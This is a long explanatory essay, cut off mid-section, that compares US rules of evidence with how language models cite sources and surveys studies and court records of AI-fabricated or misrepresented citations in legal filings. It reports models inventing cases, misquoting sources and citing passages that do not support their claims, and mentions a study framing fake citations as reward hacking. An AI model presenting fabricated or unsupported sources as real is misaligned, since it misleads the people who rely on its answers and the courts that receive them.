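# What the rules of evidence can teach about tracing and checking AI-generated claims

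## Background: what evidence law asks of a claim and how language models cite sources

The law of evidence governs what a court may consider when it decides what happened, and what a party must show before the court considers it. The judge and jury did not see the events, so they have to rely on people who may lie, forget or repeat gossip, and on documents that may be forged. In the federal courts of the United States, most of this law is in one short code, the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975 and the Supreme Court has amended many times since.

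People who use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are in a somewhat similar position. The model produces a factual claim in fluent prose, often with a reference, and the user doesn't know how it got there. The reference may lead nowhere, to a real page that doesn't address the point, or to a page whose author copied the claim from somewhere else. Courts have worked on problems like these for centuries, so their rules are a sensible place to look for ideas. It is harder to say how many of those ideas apply to language models, because that depends on what the rules cover and how models come to cite sources.

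### Four questions about a piece of proof

The official text, the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), sets a low bar for relevance. Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and a court may hear relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it. Four groups of rules matter most here.

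Under Rule 602, an ordinary witness may testify to something only if there is evidence that the witness knows it first-hand. For facts perceived with the senses, the drafters' note in Justia's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge* requires that the witness had the chance to observe the fact and actually observed it.

Rules 801 to 807 deal with hearsay, a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. The person who made the statement is the declarant. Courts exclude hearsay by default, mainly because nobody can question the declarant in front of the jury, but they admit much of it under a long list of exceptions, such as the one for records that a business routinely keeps. Under an order of the Supreme Court of the United States (2026) that took effect on December 1, a witness's earlier statement that contradicts their testimony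 is no longer hearsay if the witness is open to cross-examination, even if the witness did not make the statement under oath.

Rule 901 governs authentication. A party who offers a letter, a photograph or a log file must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. This standard is low, and it does not test whether the contents are true, so a letter can be authentic and still contain lies.

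Unlike other witnesses, experts may give opinions on events they never saw. Rule 702 therefore requires the party who calls the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

The jury gets to consider an item that passes these tests, but the other side can still attack its credibility, and the jury may give it no weight. Not every legal system screens evidence this heavily. Courts in Germany and France exclude much less and leave judges to weigh what they hear, and English civil courts no longer exclude a statement merely because it is hearsay.

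### Why a precedent is not evidence

The best-known failure of language models in court is the false case citation, in which a lawyer files a brief that relies on decisions no court ever made. The rules of evidence don't deal with this because a precedent is not evidence.

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks for testing language models, describes a scheme American lawyers commonly use, in which they identify the issue, find the legal rule, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion. In its example, someone sues a company named BusinessMart, and the court has to decide where the company has its "principal place of business". The rule comes from a Supreme Court decision, *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, which defined that as the place where a corporation's top officers direct and control it. The relevant fact is that BusinessMart's chief executive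 and board work in California. If the other side disputes where the board sits, somebody has to prove it with a witness or a document, and the rules of evidence apply to both. The legal rule doesn't have to be proved this way, since the lawyer can cite *Hertz* and the judge can read it.

This division is deliberate. Carolina Academic Press' textbook section *Judicial Notice of Law* quotes the drafters of the federal rules, who wrote that the way law reaches a court is "never a proper concern of the rules of evidence" and belongs to the rules of procedure. Rule 201, which lets a judge accept certain indisputable facts without proof, follows the same division: the drafters' note in Justia's *Rule 201* limits it to "adjudicative" facts, meaning the facts of the particular case.

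A made-up precedent is still a serious matter. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, equate citing one with relying on made-up law to win. But the remedy is in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, not the rules of evidence. Under the text in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing that law. Under a separate clause, factual contentions must have supporting evidence or be likely to have it after further investigation. Lawyers also owe courts professional duties of honesty, and can lose their licences for breaching them.

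The rules of evidence apply to AI-generated claims mostly by analogy. They don't cover false precedents, and a chatbot's statement of fact offered in court fits them awkwardly because Rule 801 defines a declarant as a person. A law-school blog at Pace University suggests that such output may need a separate category. Nobody has to follow the rules outside a courtroom, either. The reasoning behind each rule is the part worth borrowing, though it may not hold for a machine.

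### Citations from learned patterns

A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its numerical parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The introductory text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the goal of this training is a plausible continuation, which need not be true, and that when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still a confident-looking sentence.

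Language models are especially prone to errors in references. They easily reproduce the form of a reference (surname, year, title, journal, volume, pages) because it is very regular and appears so often in the training text. But no pattern links a title to its page numbers, so a model can reliably give the right ones only if it has stored them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out what to expect with patternless facts. They compared writing a valid statement with a task that is in some sense easier, sorting statements into valid ones and errors, and proved that a model which would sort badly must also write badly:

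error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the initial round of training. For each person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Birthdays also follow no pattern the model could learn, so the sorting is inaccurate for any birthday missing from the training text, and the error rate has to be high. A related result gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

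The bound applies only to a model fresh from its initial training, and a model could avoid it by answering "I don't know" to everything. Later training could in principle teach a model to hold back when unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give a blank answer no more credit than a wrong one. They also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and the dates given were 2002, 2005 and 2007, when the dissertation is from 2001.

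Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, without any search tool, for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely right, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing, even though the prompt told the model to leave blank any field it was unsure of. The more often a paper had been cited, the closer the model's reference came to the real record, and above roughly 1,200 citations it was nearly word for word. The model needed the least repetition in its training data to get titles and first authors right and far more for journal names and numbers, while publication years were unreliable throughout. One hundred references from a single 2025 model is a small sample, and newer models may well do better. Still, the pattern fits the theory and a finding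 that *PhantomBench* (2026) describes as well established, that models fabricate more about a concept the rarer it is in their training data.

Niimi also gives an example from marketing. Asked for papers on RFM, a method of customer analysis, the model returned an article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, with a title beginning "RFM and CLV", in volume 12 of a marketing journal, pages 1 to 10. The article does not exist. Some of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal's name appear in different real publications, and the other details are made up. Liu and colleagues give a legal example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at page 348 of volume 995 in that series of law reports is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Both are fabricated citations, which are references to a source that does not exist, or references that combine the name of one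 source with the location of another.

### Citations from retrieved documents

Many systems now search before they write. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents relevant to the question and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with markers that point to those passages. When the markers work as intended, every cited source exists.

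An answer can still draw on the model's parameters as well as on the supplied passages. *FACTUM* (2026) links the attention layers to bringing in material from the supplied documents, and the feed-forward layers to applying what the model stored in training. The stored material can disagree with the documents, as in one of the paper's illustrations, where the model states a correct fact but cites a passage that conflicts with it. This is a misrepresented source, meaning a real source cited for something it does not say.

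In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often a model's claims come from its parameters instead of the retrieved passages. They took a fact that appeared in both the answer and the passages, typically a date, changed it to a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false date, it had used the passages. If it gave the original, the date came from its parameters. Across six openly available models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from the parameters. The figure depends on how far the false date is from the original. In one model it was 8.2% when they moved the date by 18 to 40 years, and 4.6% when they moved it by 2 to 5.

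In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims that came from the model's parameters still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims that came from the passages. A citation next to a sentence is therefore weak evidence of where the sentence came from. All six models were small by current standards, with at most about 15 billion parameters, so the percentages may not transfer to commercial systems.

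### Citations from an agent's search

An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop. "Deep research" products use several agents to write long reports with citations. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this process to a game of telephone. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three systems they examined, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. The text gets shorter at each handover, and either the claim or its citation can change.

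Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from every stage and compared each one only with the input to that stage. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the input did not support it, or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

| Stage in AI-Q | Sentences or snippets with a mistake |
|---|---|
| Searcher, copying snippets from one page | 3.8% |
| Searcher, summarising all pages found for a query | 62.0% |
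| Researcher, writing notes | 70.8% |
| Orchestrator, writing the report | 30.9% |

These figures are rough because another model did the grading, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of the 50 sentences they checked. But the gap between copying from one page and merging many pages is too wide for grading errors to explain.

Models that search the web may still cite invented sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten search-equipped models and agents, mostly from 2025. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses failed to open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large public archive of old web pages. Some of these may be real pages that the archive missed. But for four OpenAI models, none of the addresses that failed to open had an archived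 copy, as one would expect if the models had made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results. Rao and colleagues could not see inside the systems to confirm this explanation.

Even if a citation's link works and the cited passage supports the claim, the source may be unreliable. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

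### An invented example: the Model K pump

In this invented example, someone asks an AI assistant how reliable a medical pump is. The assistant reports that "Model K pumps failed in 3.1% of 1,200 recorded uses" and cites three web pages. All three depend on one hospital memo, which recorded 31 failures in 1,000 uses.

The number of uses doesn't match the memo, though the percentage does. At 3.1%, 1,200 uses would mean about 37 failures, but the hospital counted 31. The three citations also make the claim look better supported than it is, since a reader will probably assume there were three separate counts when there was only one.

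In court, the only people with personal knowledge would be those who used the pumps or saw them fail. If someone offers the memo to prove the failure rate, its writer is the declarant, and the writer may have relied on what colleagues reported. Someone would have to show that the memo came from the hospital. An expert who based an opinion on it would have to explain why the method was sound, including what the staff counted as a failure. If a patient sued the manufacturer, the lawyers could argue about all of this before a jury heard the figure of 3.1%. They could also cite an earlier decision on the liability of pump makers without calling a witness, provided that the decision existed.

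## How often AI-assisted court filings cite false authorities

Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted court filings cite decisions that do not exist or do not support the argument. The evidence is a list of cases in which a court caught someone doing this, and a few experiments on how often particular models and research tools get the law wrong. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the list, which had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hallucinations here are false material that a model presents as fact.

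Charlotin doesn't find the number alarming. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Liu and colleagues, who merged his list with cases they had found, think the problem is systemic and that better models won't fix it. They disagree partly because of what the list leaves out.

### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sorted the AI errors discussed in court decisions into five types. One type concerns the "pincite", the exact page of a decision where the quoted or paraphrased passage should appear.

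| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
| Case name mismatch | The name belongs to one case and the reference to another | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Incorrect pincite | The case is right but the page is wrong | A test excerpt points to page 511 for a passage on page 514 |
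| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words do not appear in the case | A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a sentence about courts' power "to police themselves" that is not in the decision |
| Content misrepresentation | The case does not support the point | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on what a plaintiff must show about defamatory words, which the decision does not address |

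Non-existent citations and name mismatches are both fabricated citations. Liu and colleagues explain in a blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, that a database lookup can expose them, but someone has to open the decision to find the other errors. A misrepresented case is probably the most dangerous of the five errors, because an opponent who looks it up will find a real case under the right name.

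Charlotin's list sorts errors in a similar way, so it gives some idea of their relative frequency. In late January 2026, its fifty newest entries covered decisions from 13 to 26 January. Of those entries, 47 involved at least one fabricated case, 16 a misrepresented case or document, and 11 a false quotation. Fabricated authorities were the only error in 27 of the entries.

A judge who searches a legal database for a reference and finds nothing will strongly suspect within a minute that the case is invented, but detecting a misrepresented case requires reading it. The errors caught in court therefore don't show that models mostly invent cases. Liu and colleagues rechecked 300 summaries of court rulings that models from 2024 or earlier had written from only the case's reference and year, and could confirm just 42 as correct. The task was hard for those models, and current ones may do much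 better, but the result suggests that subtler errors are not rare.

The kinds of errors in these filings may also be changing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If so, a list of mainly fabricated cases will miss a growing part of the problem.

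### What gets a case onto the list

Charlotin began collecting cases in April 2025, after he noticed while teaching how little data there was on the subject. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags decisions. His *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court did more than mention AI briefly and concluded, or at least suggested, that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's allegation isn't enough.

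Charlotin makes some exceptions, which he describes as judgment calls, for decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. His January 2026 entry for *Mendez v. City of Topeka* is also unusual. The court had not determined whether the plaintiff's brief contained any hallucinations, but Charlotin's own citation-checking software found at least two.

The term "cases" is also slightly imprecise, because one lawsuit can appear more than once. Several entries have a "(2)" after the name, and the January page lists both *Future Field Solutions v. Nordstrand* and *Future Field Solutions, LLC v. Van Norstrand*, from the same Maryland court on the same day. Not every entry records a punishment, since many courts only gave a warning.

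The list has grown quickly. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) covers the period up to mid-December 2025 and calls the growth that year an "explosion". Vaquill, which sells legal data, recorded the total in October 2026.

| Date | Cases on the list | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | 979 | Charlotin |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
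| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

The pace seems to have slowed during 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

It is too early to be sure the decline is real. The quarterly figures seem to go by the date of the decision, so the counts for recent quarters are still rising. Charlotin's list grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but it held only 117 decisions from October and November, so at least 33 of the new entries were older decisions. The third quarter has 86 fewer cases than the first, and later additions could narrow or close that gap. Judges also rule some time after a document is filed, so the third-quarter figure partly reflects filings from earlier in the year.

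Liu and colleagues illustrate the trend with a graph of the cumulative number of filings, which would keep climbing even if the number of new cases fell every month. The graph is therefore weak evidence of continued growth, although yearly totals did rise steeply through 2025.

### The cases that nobody lists

A false citation has to pass through several stages before it adds to Charlotin's total:

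listed cases = filings with AI errors × share that someone notices × share that a judge writes about × share that Charlotin finds

The length of the list depends on both how often filings cite false authorities and how often judges notice. Suppose judges used to notice one false citation in five and now notice two in five because their clerks look up every case. The list would double even though filings had become no worse. If errors shifted from invented cases to subtle misreadings, which are harder to notice, the list could shrink while filings got worse.

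Courts miss some false citations. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes a Georgia order in which a judge sided with a party who had apparently relied on AI-generated fake cases. An appeals panel later threw the order out. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance dispute on Charlotin's list, the official handling part of the case found that false material from a brief had nearly ended up in a judicial order. Counts include only errors that come to light, as these two did, so they leave out false citations that neither the opponent nor the judge looks up.

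Other cases can go unrecorded even after someone notices the false citation. A judge can disregard it without mentioning AI, or the parties can settle before there is a decision. Court records are also easier to search in some countries than in others. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong for that reason, and 1,492 of the 2,184 entries in October 2026, about 68%, were American. That share does not establish that American lawyers are more careless than others.

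Totals also depend on which cases a tracker counts. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

Some entries may blame AI for a human mistake. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers listed the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Often the court inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors, without an admission. That inference is usually sensible for invented cases. Liu and colleagues found a made-up citation discussed in a Puerto Rico case in 2009, but they describe invented citations as rare before language models. The inference is less safe for small errors. When Liu and colleagues ran an AI checker on appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, it found more than ten mistakes that people had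 made. One brief placed *Vela v. City of Houston* in volume 216 of a series of law reports instead of volume 276, a slip that could easily be mistaken for a hallucination in a 2026 filing.

Even a complete list would not give a rate, because a rate also requires the number of filings prepared with AI. Liu and colleagues cite official statistics showing 633,000 civil cases pending in the federal courts in 2025. The American entries on Charlotin's list equal about 0.24% of that number, though not all of them are federal civil cases. This supports Charlotin's view that there aren't many known cases, but it isn't an error rate, because many of the 633,000 cases may contain no AI-written documents and others may contain dozens.

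AI use is widespread. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The figures don't show how many of them used it to find cases, or how many checked the results.

*The New Pro Se* (2026) compares complaints that self-represented people filed in federal civil cases before and after the release of ChatGPT. Among complaints not written on standard forms, the later ones flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 3.98 in the earlier ones. That is 51% more citations to check in the same length of text, whether or not the average citation has become less reliable.

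### Who gets caught

Vaquill downloaded the list on 12 October 2026 and found that 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%, involved self-represented litigants. Another 587 involved lawyers, and about 20 involved only others, such as judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses. One of Charlotin's January entries, from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, lists a judge as the user of AI and records four fabricated cases.

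The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the October download. The share due to self-represented people has hardly changed in Charlotin's data, at least recently, although Liu and colleagues write that it has risen every year. In October 2025 the American entries included 160 cases with self-represented litigants and 114 with lawyers, so self-represented litigants made up 58% of the two groups, and their share was almost the same a year later.

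The October 2025 figures come from Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the most detailed look at which lawyers get caught. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, downloaded the American entries and kept those involving lawyers or paralegals. She removed one duplicate and two cases that concerned self-represented people, which left 114 decisions from June 2023 to early October 2025. She then read the court orders and searched court records and law firms' websites to find out whom each lawyer represented and how large the firm was.

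The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices, because some briefs came from more than one firm. Of the 129, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Eleven were larger firms, and two were government offices. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35, and the other 15 cases fit neither label. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one appeared in four cases within 30 days.

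Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a solo or small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. This is well supported as a description of who gets caught, but it doesn't show that lawyers in small firms make more of these errors per filing. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careless. A fair comparison would require knowing how many filings each kind of firm produces and how many of those involve AI. Large firms may well make fewer of these errors, since they can afford research subscriptions and junior staff to check citations. They may also be better at finding an error and withdrawing it before a judge writes about it.

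The part of the description about ChatGPT is less certain. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. In Vaquill's data a year later, 117 of 587 lawyer entries named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) likewise reports that those caught were most often using chatbots. But ChatGPT has so many users that it could appear most often even if it is no more error-prone than its competitors.

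### How often free ChatGPT models fabricate cases

An experiment can avoid some of these problems, because the researchers see every citation, not only those a judge objected to. Liu and colleagues wrote 92 prompts asking for legal documents like those in which courts had found hallucinations. They gave the same prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. Liu and colleagues checked them all in CourtListener, a free collection of American court decisions, and Westlaw, a large subscription database.

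A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the reference. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

These percentages refer to citations, and one document contains many. If each of the eight models wrote one document per prompt, there were 736 documents with an average of about 11 citations each. For a document with 11 citations, if errors occur independently at rate r, then

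chance of at least one fabricated citation = 1 − (1 − r)¹¹

This gives about 13% at the GPT-4o rate and about 53% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would make the real shares lower. But the newer models put more citations into each document than the older ones, which pushes the GPT-5.1 figure up. A citation error rate that seems tolerable can still leave a large share of documents with at least one error.

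The newer models also cite less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had over 500 citations, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. An obscure case may suit the argument better than a landmark, but it is harder to verify. Models are also more likely to get it wrong if law follows the pattern Niimi found in computer science, where accuracy fell as papers became less cited.

Liu and colleagues did not count wrong page numbers, altered quotations or real cases that fail to support the argument. All the rates are therefore lower bounds on the share of bad citations, and even a model that scored 0% could have misdescribed every case it cited.

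The experiment may also overstate how often AI-assisted filings cite false authorities. The prompts imitate filings that had already gone wrong, so they may be harder than ordinary legal drafting. Nobody edited or checked the documents, as a careful lawyer would before filing. The models were free defaults, which may have been weaker than those paying customers had at the time.

OpenAI and its competitors have also released newer models since GPT-5.1. Charlotin attributes the falling quarterly counts to improved models. That explanation could be right for 2026, even though the experiment found the opposite trend up to late 2025. To find out, someone would have to give the same 92 prompts to current models.

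### When a missing case is not a fake one

Anyone measuring fabrication has to decide how to treat a citation that a search doesn't find, because the case may be invented or the database may be incomplete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) compares the same AI-written legal text with two versions of a national registry of court decisions, the second built ten weeks after the first. The measured hallucination rate fell from 15–21% with the first version to 0.1–1.1% with the second. The ranking of the four AI systems also changed, so the test could not establish which system was best.

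*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of citations in several fields, did not count unverifiable citations as fabricated, which can hide fabrications. This hardly mattered for academic and medical papers, since large public indexes cover nearly all of them. But legal citations were unverifiable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones. The 17.87% fabrication rate for legal citations under a neutral prompt may therefore be too low, because some of the unverifiable citations could also be fake.

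Liu and colleagues had access to Westlaw as well as a free database, so their figures are more trustworthy on this point than those from a test that relies on one free source. Differences in database coverage are still a good reason not to compare legal hallucination rates from different studies as if they measured the same thing.

### Research tools sold to lawyers

Lawyers can also buy AI research tools that search a legal database before answering, which in theory should prevent invented cases. Some vendors advertised their products as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that claim on Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison. They fixed their plan in advance and asked more than 200 legal questions, some with a false premise to see whether the tool would correct it.

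The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites this result as the main evidence that such products make mistakes. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) compares it with a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models, but the comparison is rough because the 58% comes from a different study with different questions.

These rates also don't show that the tools are worse than GPT-5.1, at 6.57%, because the two studies measured different things. Magesh and colleagues scored whole answers and counted one as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Liu and colleagues scored single citations and checked only whether the case existed under that name. If an answer cited five real cases and misread one, the first method would count the whole answer as hallucinated, but the second would find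 no errors.

Magesh and colleagues tested tools from 2024. Vendors have since replaced the underlying models and renamed some of the products, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest. But the study showed that searching real documents does not by itself prevent false legal claims, and later court decisions are consistent with that finding.

Charlotin's list includes two such decisions from May 2025. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tools and Google Gemini, and their brief contained two invented cases and several false quotations. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a lawyer who had used Lexis+ AI pointed out that LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free legal citations".

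Vaquill reports that in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that buying a tool from a reputable legal technology company doesn't remove the risk. In October, according to *Commit or Abstain?*, another federal court dealt with filings whose author had taken legal statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

We can't tell from these decisions how often the products fail, because nobody knows how many lawyers used them without trouble. The decisions also rest largely on the lawyers' own accounts of their research, and a lawyer facing a penalty has some reason to name a respected legal product. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another 2026 appeal, the lawyer named the legal research services Casetext and vLex among her sources, and the court did not determine which source had produced the errors.

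## Deciding whose credibility a claim depends on

Anyone checking a claim needs to know early on whose work to doubt, which the *Fletcher* court never found out. A careless lawyer, an unreliable website and a model that invents cases call for different checks. The rule against hearsay similarly depends on who made a statement and whether anyone can question that person about it.

### Four ways a statement can mislead

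*Rationale for Hearsay Rule*, a section of a legal handbook, uses the sentence "I saw the accused shoot the victim" to show how testimony can go wrong. The witness may have had only a split second to look, or may not have been wearing their glasses. If the shooting happened ten years ago, the witness may since have absorbed someone else's account into their memory. The witness may be lying. The words can mislead even when the witness saw clearly, remembers well and is honest. Perhaps the accused fired and the victim fell, but a second person was shooting too.

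Lawyers call misperception, faulty memory, insincerity and ambiguity the hearsay dangers, although testimony in court suffers from them too. The name comes from a 1948 article by Edmund Morgan. In notes that appear in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), the drafters of the federal rules cite Morgan for perception, memory and narration, and treat sincerity as an aspect of those three.

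A court has three ways to expose these problems in a live witness. The witness takes an oath, and so risks prosecution for lying. The witness testifies in front of the judge or jury, who can watch their manner, and usually in front of the person they accuse. The other side's lawyer can cross-examine the witness, for example about the glasses. The drafters were not very confident in any of these. They thought the oath was perhaps less effective than it used to be, and described faith in cross-examination as a "belief, or perhaps hope".

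A lawyer can't cross-examine someone who isn't in court. If a police officer repeats what a bystander said about a shooting, the lawyer can question the officer, but the officer may not know how good the bystander's eyesight is.

The hearsay rule applies only when a party uses a statement to prove that the statement is true. In the drafters' example, a car manufacturer ended a dealer's franchise and offered customers' letters of complaint to show why. The letters could explain the decision even if every complaint was mistaken. Similarly, someone who produces a chatbot transcript to prove that a user received bad medical advice isn't relying on the advice being correct.

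### What replaces cross-examination

The law admits hearsay in circumstances that are supposed to make it trustworthy without cross-examination. The drafters thought that much hearsay is better than live testimony, and that refusing it would be foolish when there is no other evidence.

Rule 803(6), as given in *Rules of Evidence*, makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event. The organisation must have kept the record as part of its regular activity and must have made such records as a regular practice. A qualified witness or a written certificate must show all this, and the exception doesn't apply if the source or the method of preparation suggests that the record is untrustworthy.

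The handbook section *Business Records* gives the usual reasons for trusting business records: staff check them systematically, routine makes people precise, and most businesses couldn't operate for long without accurate ones. A hospital that orders drugs according to its stock records will soon notice if those records are wrong. Routine and the organisation's reliance on its records therefore take the place of cross-examination.

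The exception for excited utterances has a different basis. It admits a statement about a startling event if the speaker was still under the stress of it, on the theory that shock leaves people no chance to make up a lie. Hutchins and Slesinger objected in 1928 that excitement also makes people worse observers. If they were right, the statements it admits are less likely to be lies but more likely to rest on misperception. The drafters mentioned the objection but kept the exception because many courts had accepted it.

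Neither reason does much to support a chatbot's answers. A chatbot answers questions routinely, but the company that runs it doesn't usually rely on those answers in its own business, so the company may never notice a false one. A quick reply isn't a sign of honesty either, because models reply quickly to everything.

### The pin on the map

On a dark night in January 2003, Border Patrol agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border. Prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally after an earlier removal. He said he had still been in Mexico, waiting for instructions from a smuggler, and that the agents must have crossed the border by accident.

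One of the agents, Garcia, testified that she had recorded the coordinates of the arrest with a handheld GPS device. Prosecutors also introduced a Google Earth satellite image in which a digital pin labelled with those coordinates was clearly north of the border. Garcia hadn't made the image. The defence lawyer could cross-examine her about the coordinates, but no witness could say where the pin had come from.

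A Google Earth user can add a pin by typing in coordinates, in which case the program places and labels it, or by clicking anywhere on the map and typing any label. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, Judge Kozinski (2015) wrote for a federal appeals court that a pin placed by hand would be "classic hearsay", like an X on a paper map with the words "hidden treasure". A pin placed by the program is not hearsay, because the rule covers only what a person asserts. The judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves to find out how the pin in this case had been made. An identical pin appeared, so they concluded that the program had placed the original and upheld the conviction.

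*Case o' The Week* (2015), a blog post about the decision, shows how little a reader can learn from the pin itself. It describes two hypothetical pins on opposite sides of the border, one from Google's software and one from a liar, and asks whether readers can tell which is which.

The judges' experiment was good evidence that the program had placed the pin. It didn't establish that Google had drawn the border in the right place or that Garcia's GPS device was accurate. Kozinski acknowledged that machines can malfunction and that people can tamper with them, but he regarded this as a matter for authentication. On his view, the prosecutors would have had to show that Google Earth was reliable if the defence had objected to authentication, but it had objected only to hearsay.

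An authentication objection might not have achieved much. *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (Welton, 2024) criticises courts for sending defendants to the rules of authentication, because these set such a low threshold. Welton's main example is Angelo Weeden, whom prosecutors in Pennsylvania accused of firing a gun twice. They relied on a report from ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots by their sound. An appeals court held that nobody could cross-examine the report's declarant, because a computer had generated the report automatically. Yet one Massachusetts police station had reported that ShotSpotter worked less than half the time. Welton suggests that the court could have given Weeden the system's error rates or let him call its programmers to the stand. Because ShotSpotter relies on machine learning, Welton thinks the error rates would probably have been more useful to him than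 the source code.

### Roth's black box dangers

*Machine Testimony* (2017), by Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth, is the most detailed attempt to fill this gap, and it also opens with the Google Earth case. Roth agrees that machine output isn't hearsay, but she argues that some of it depends on the machine's credibility, just as testimony depends on the credibility of a witness.

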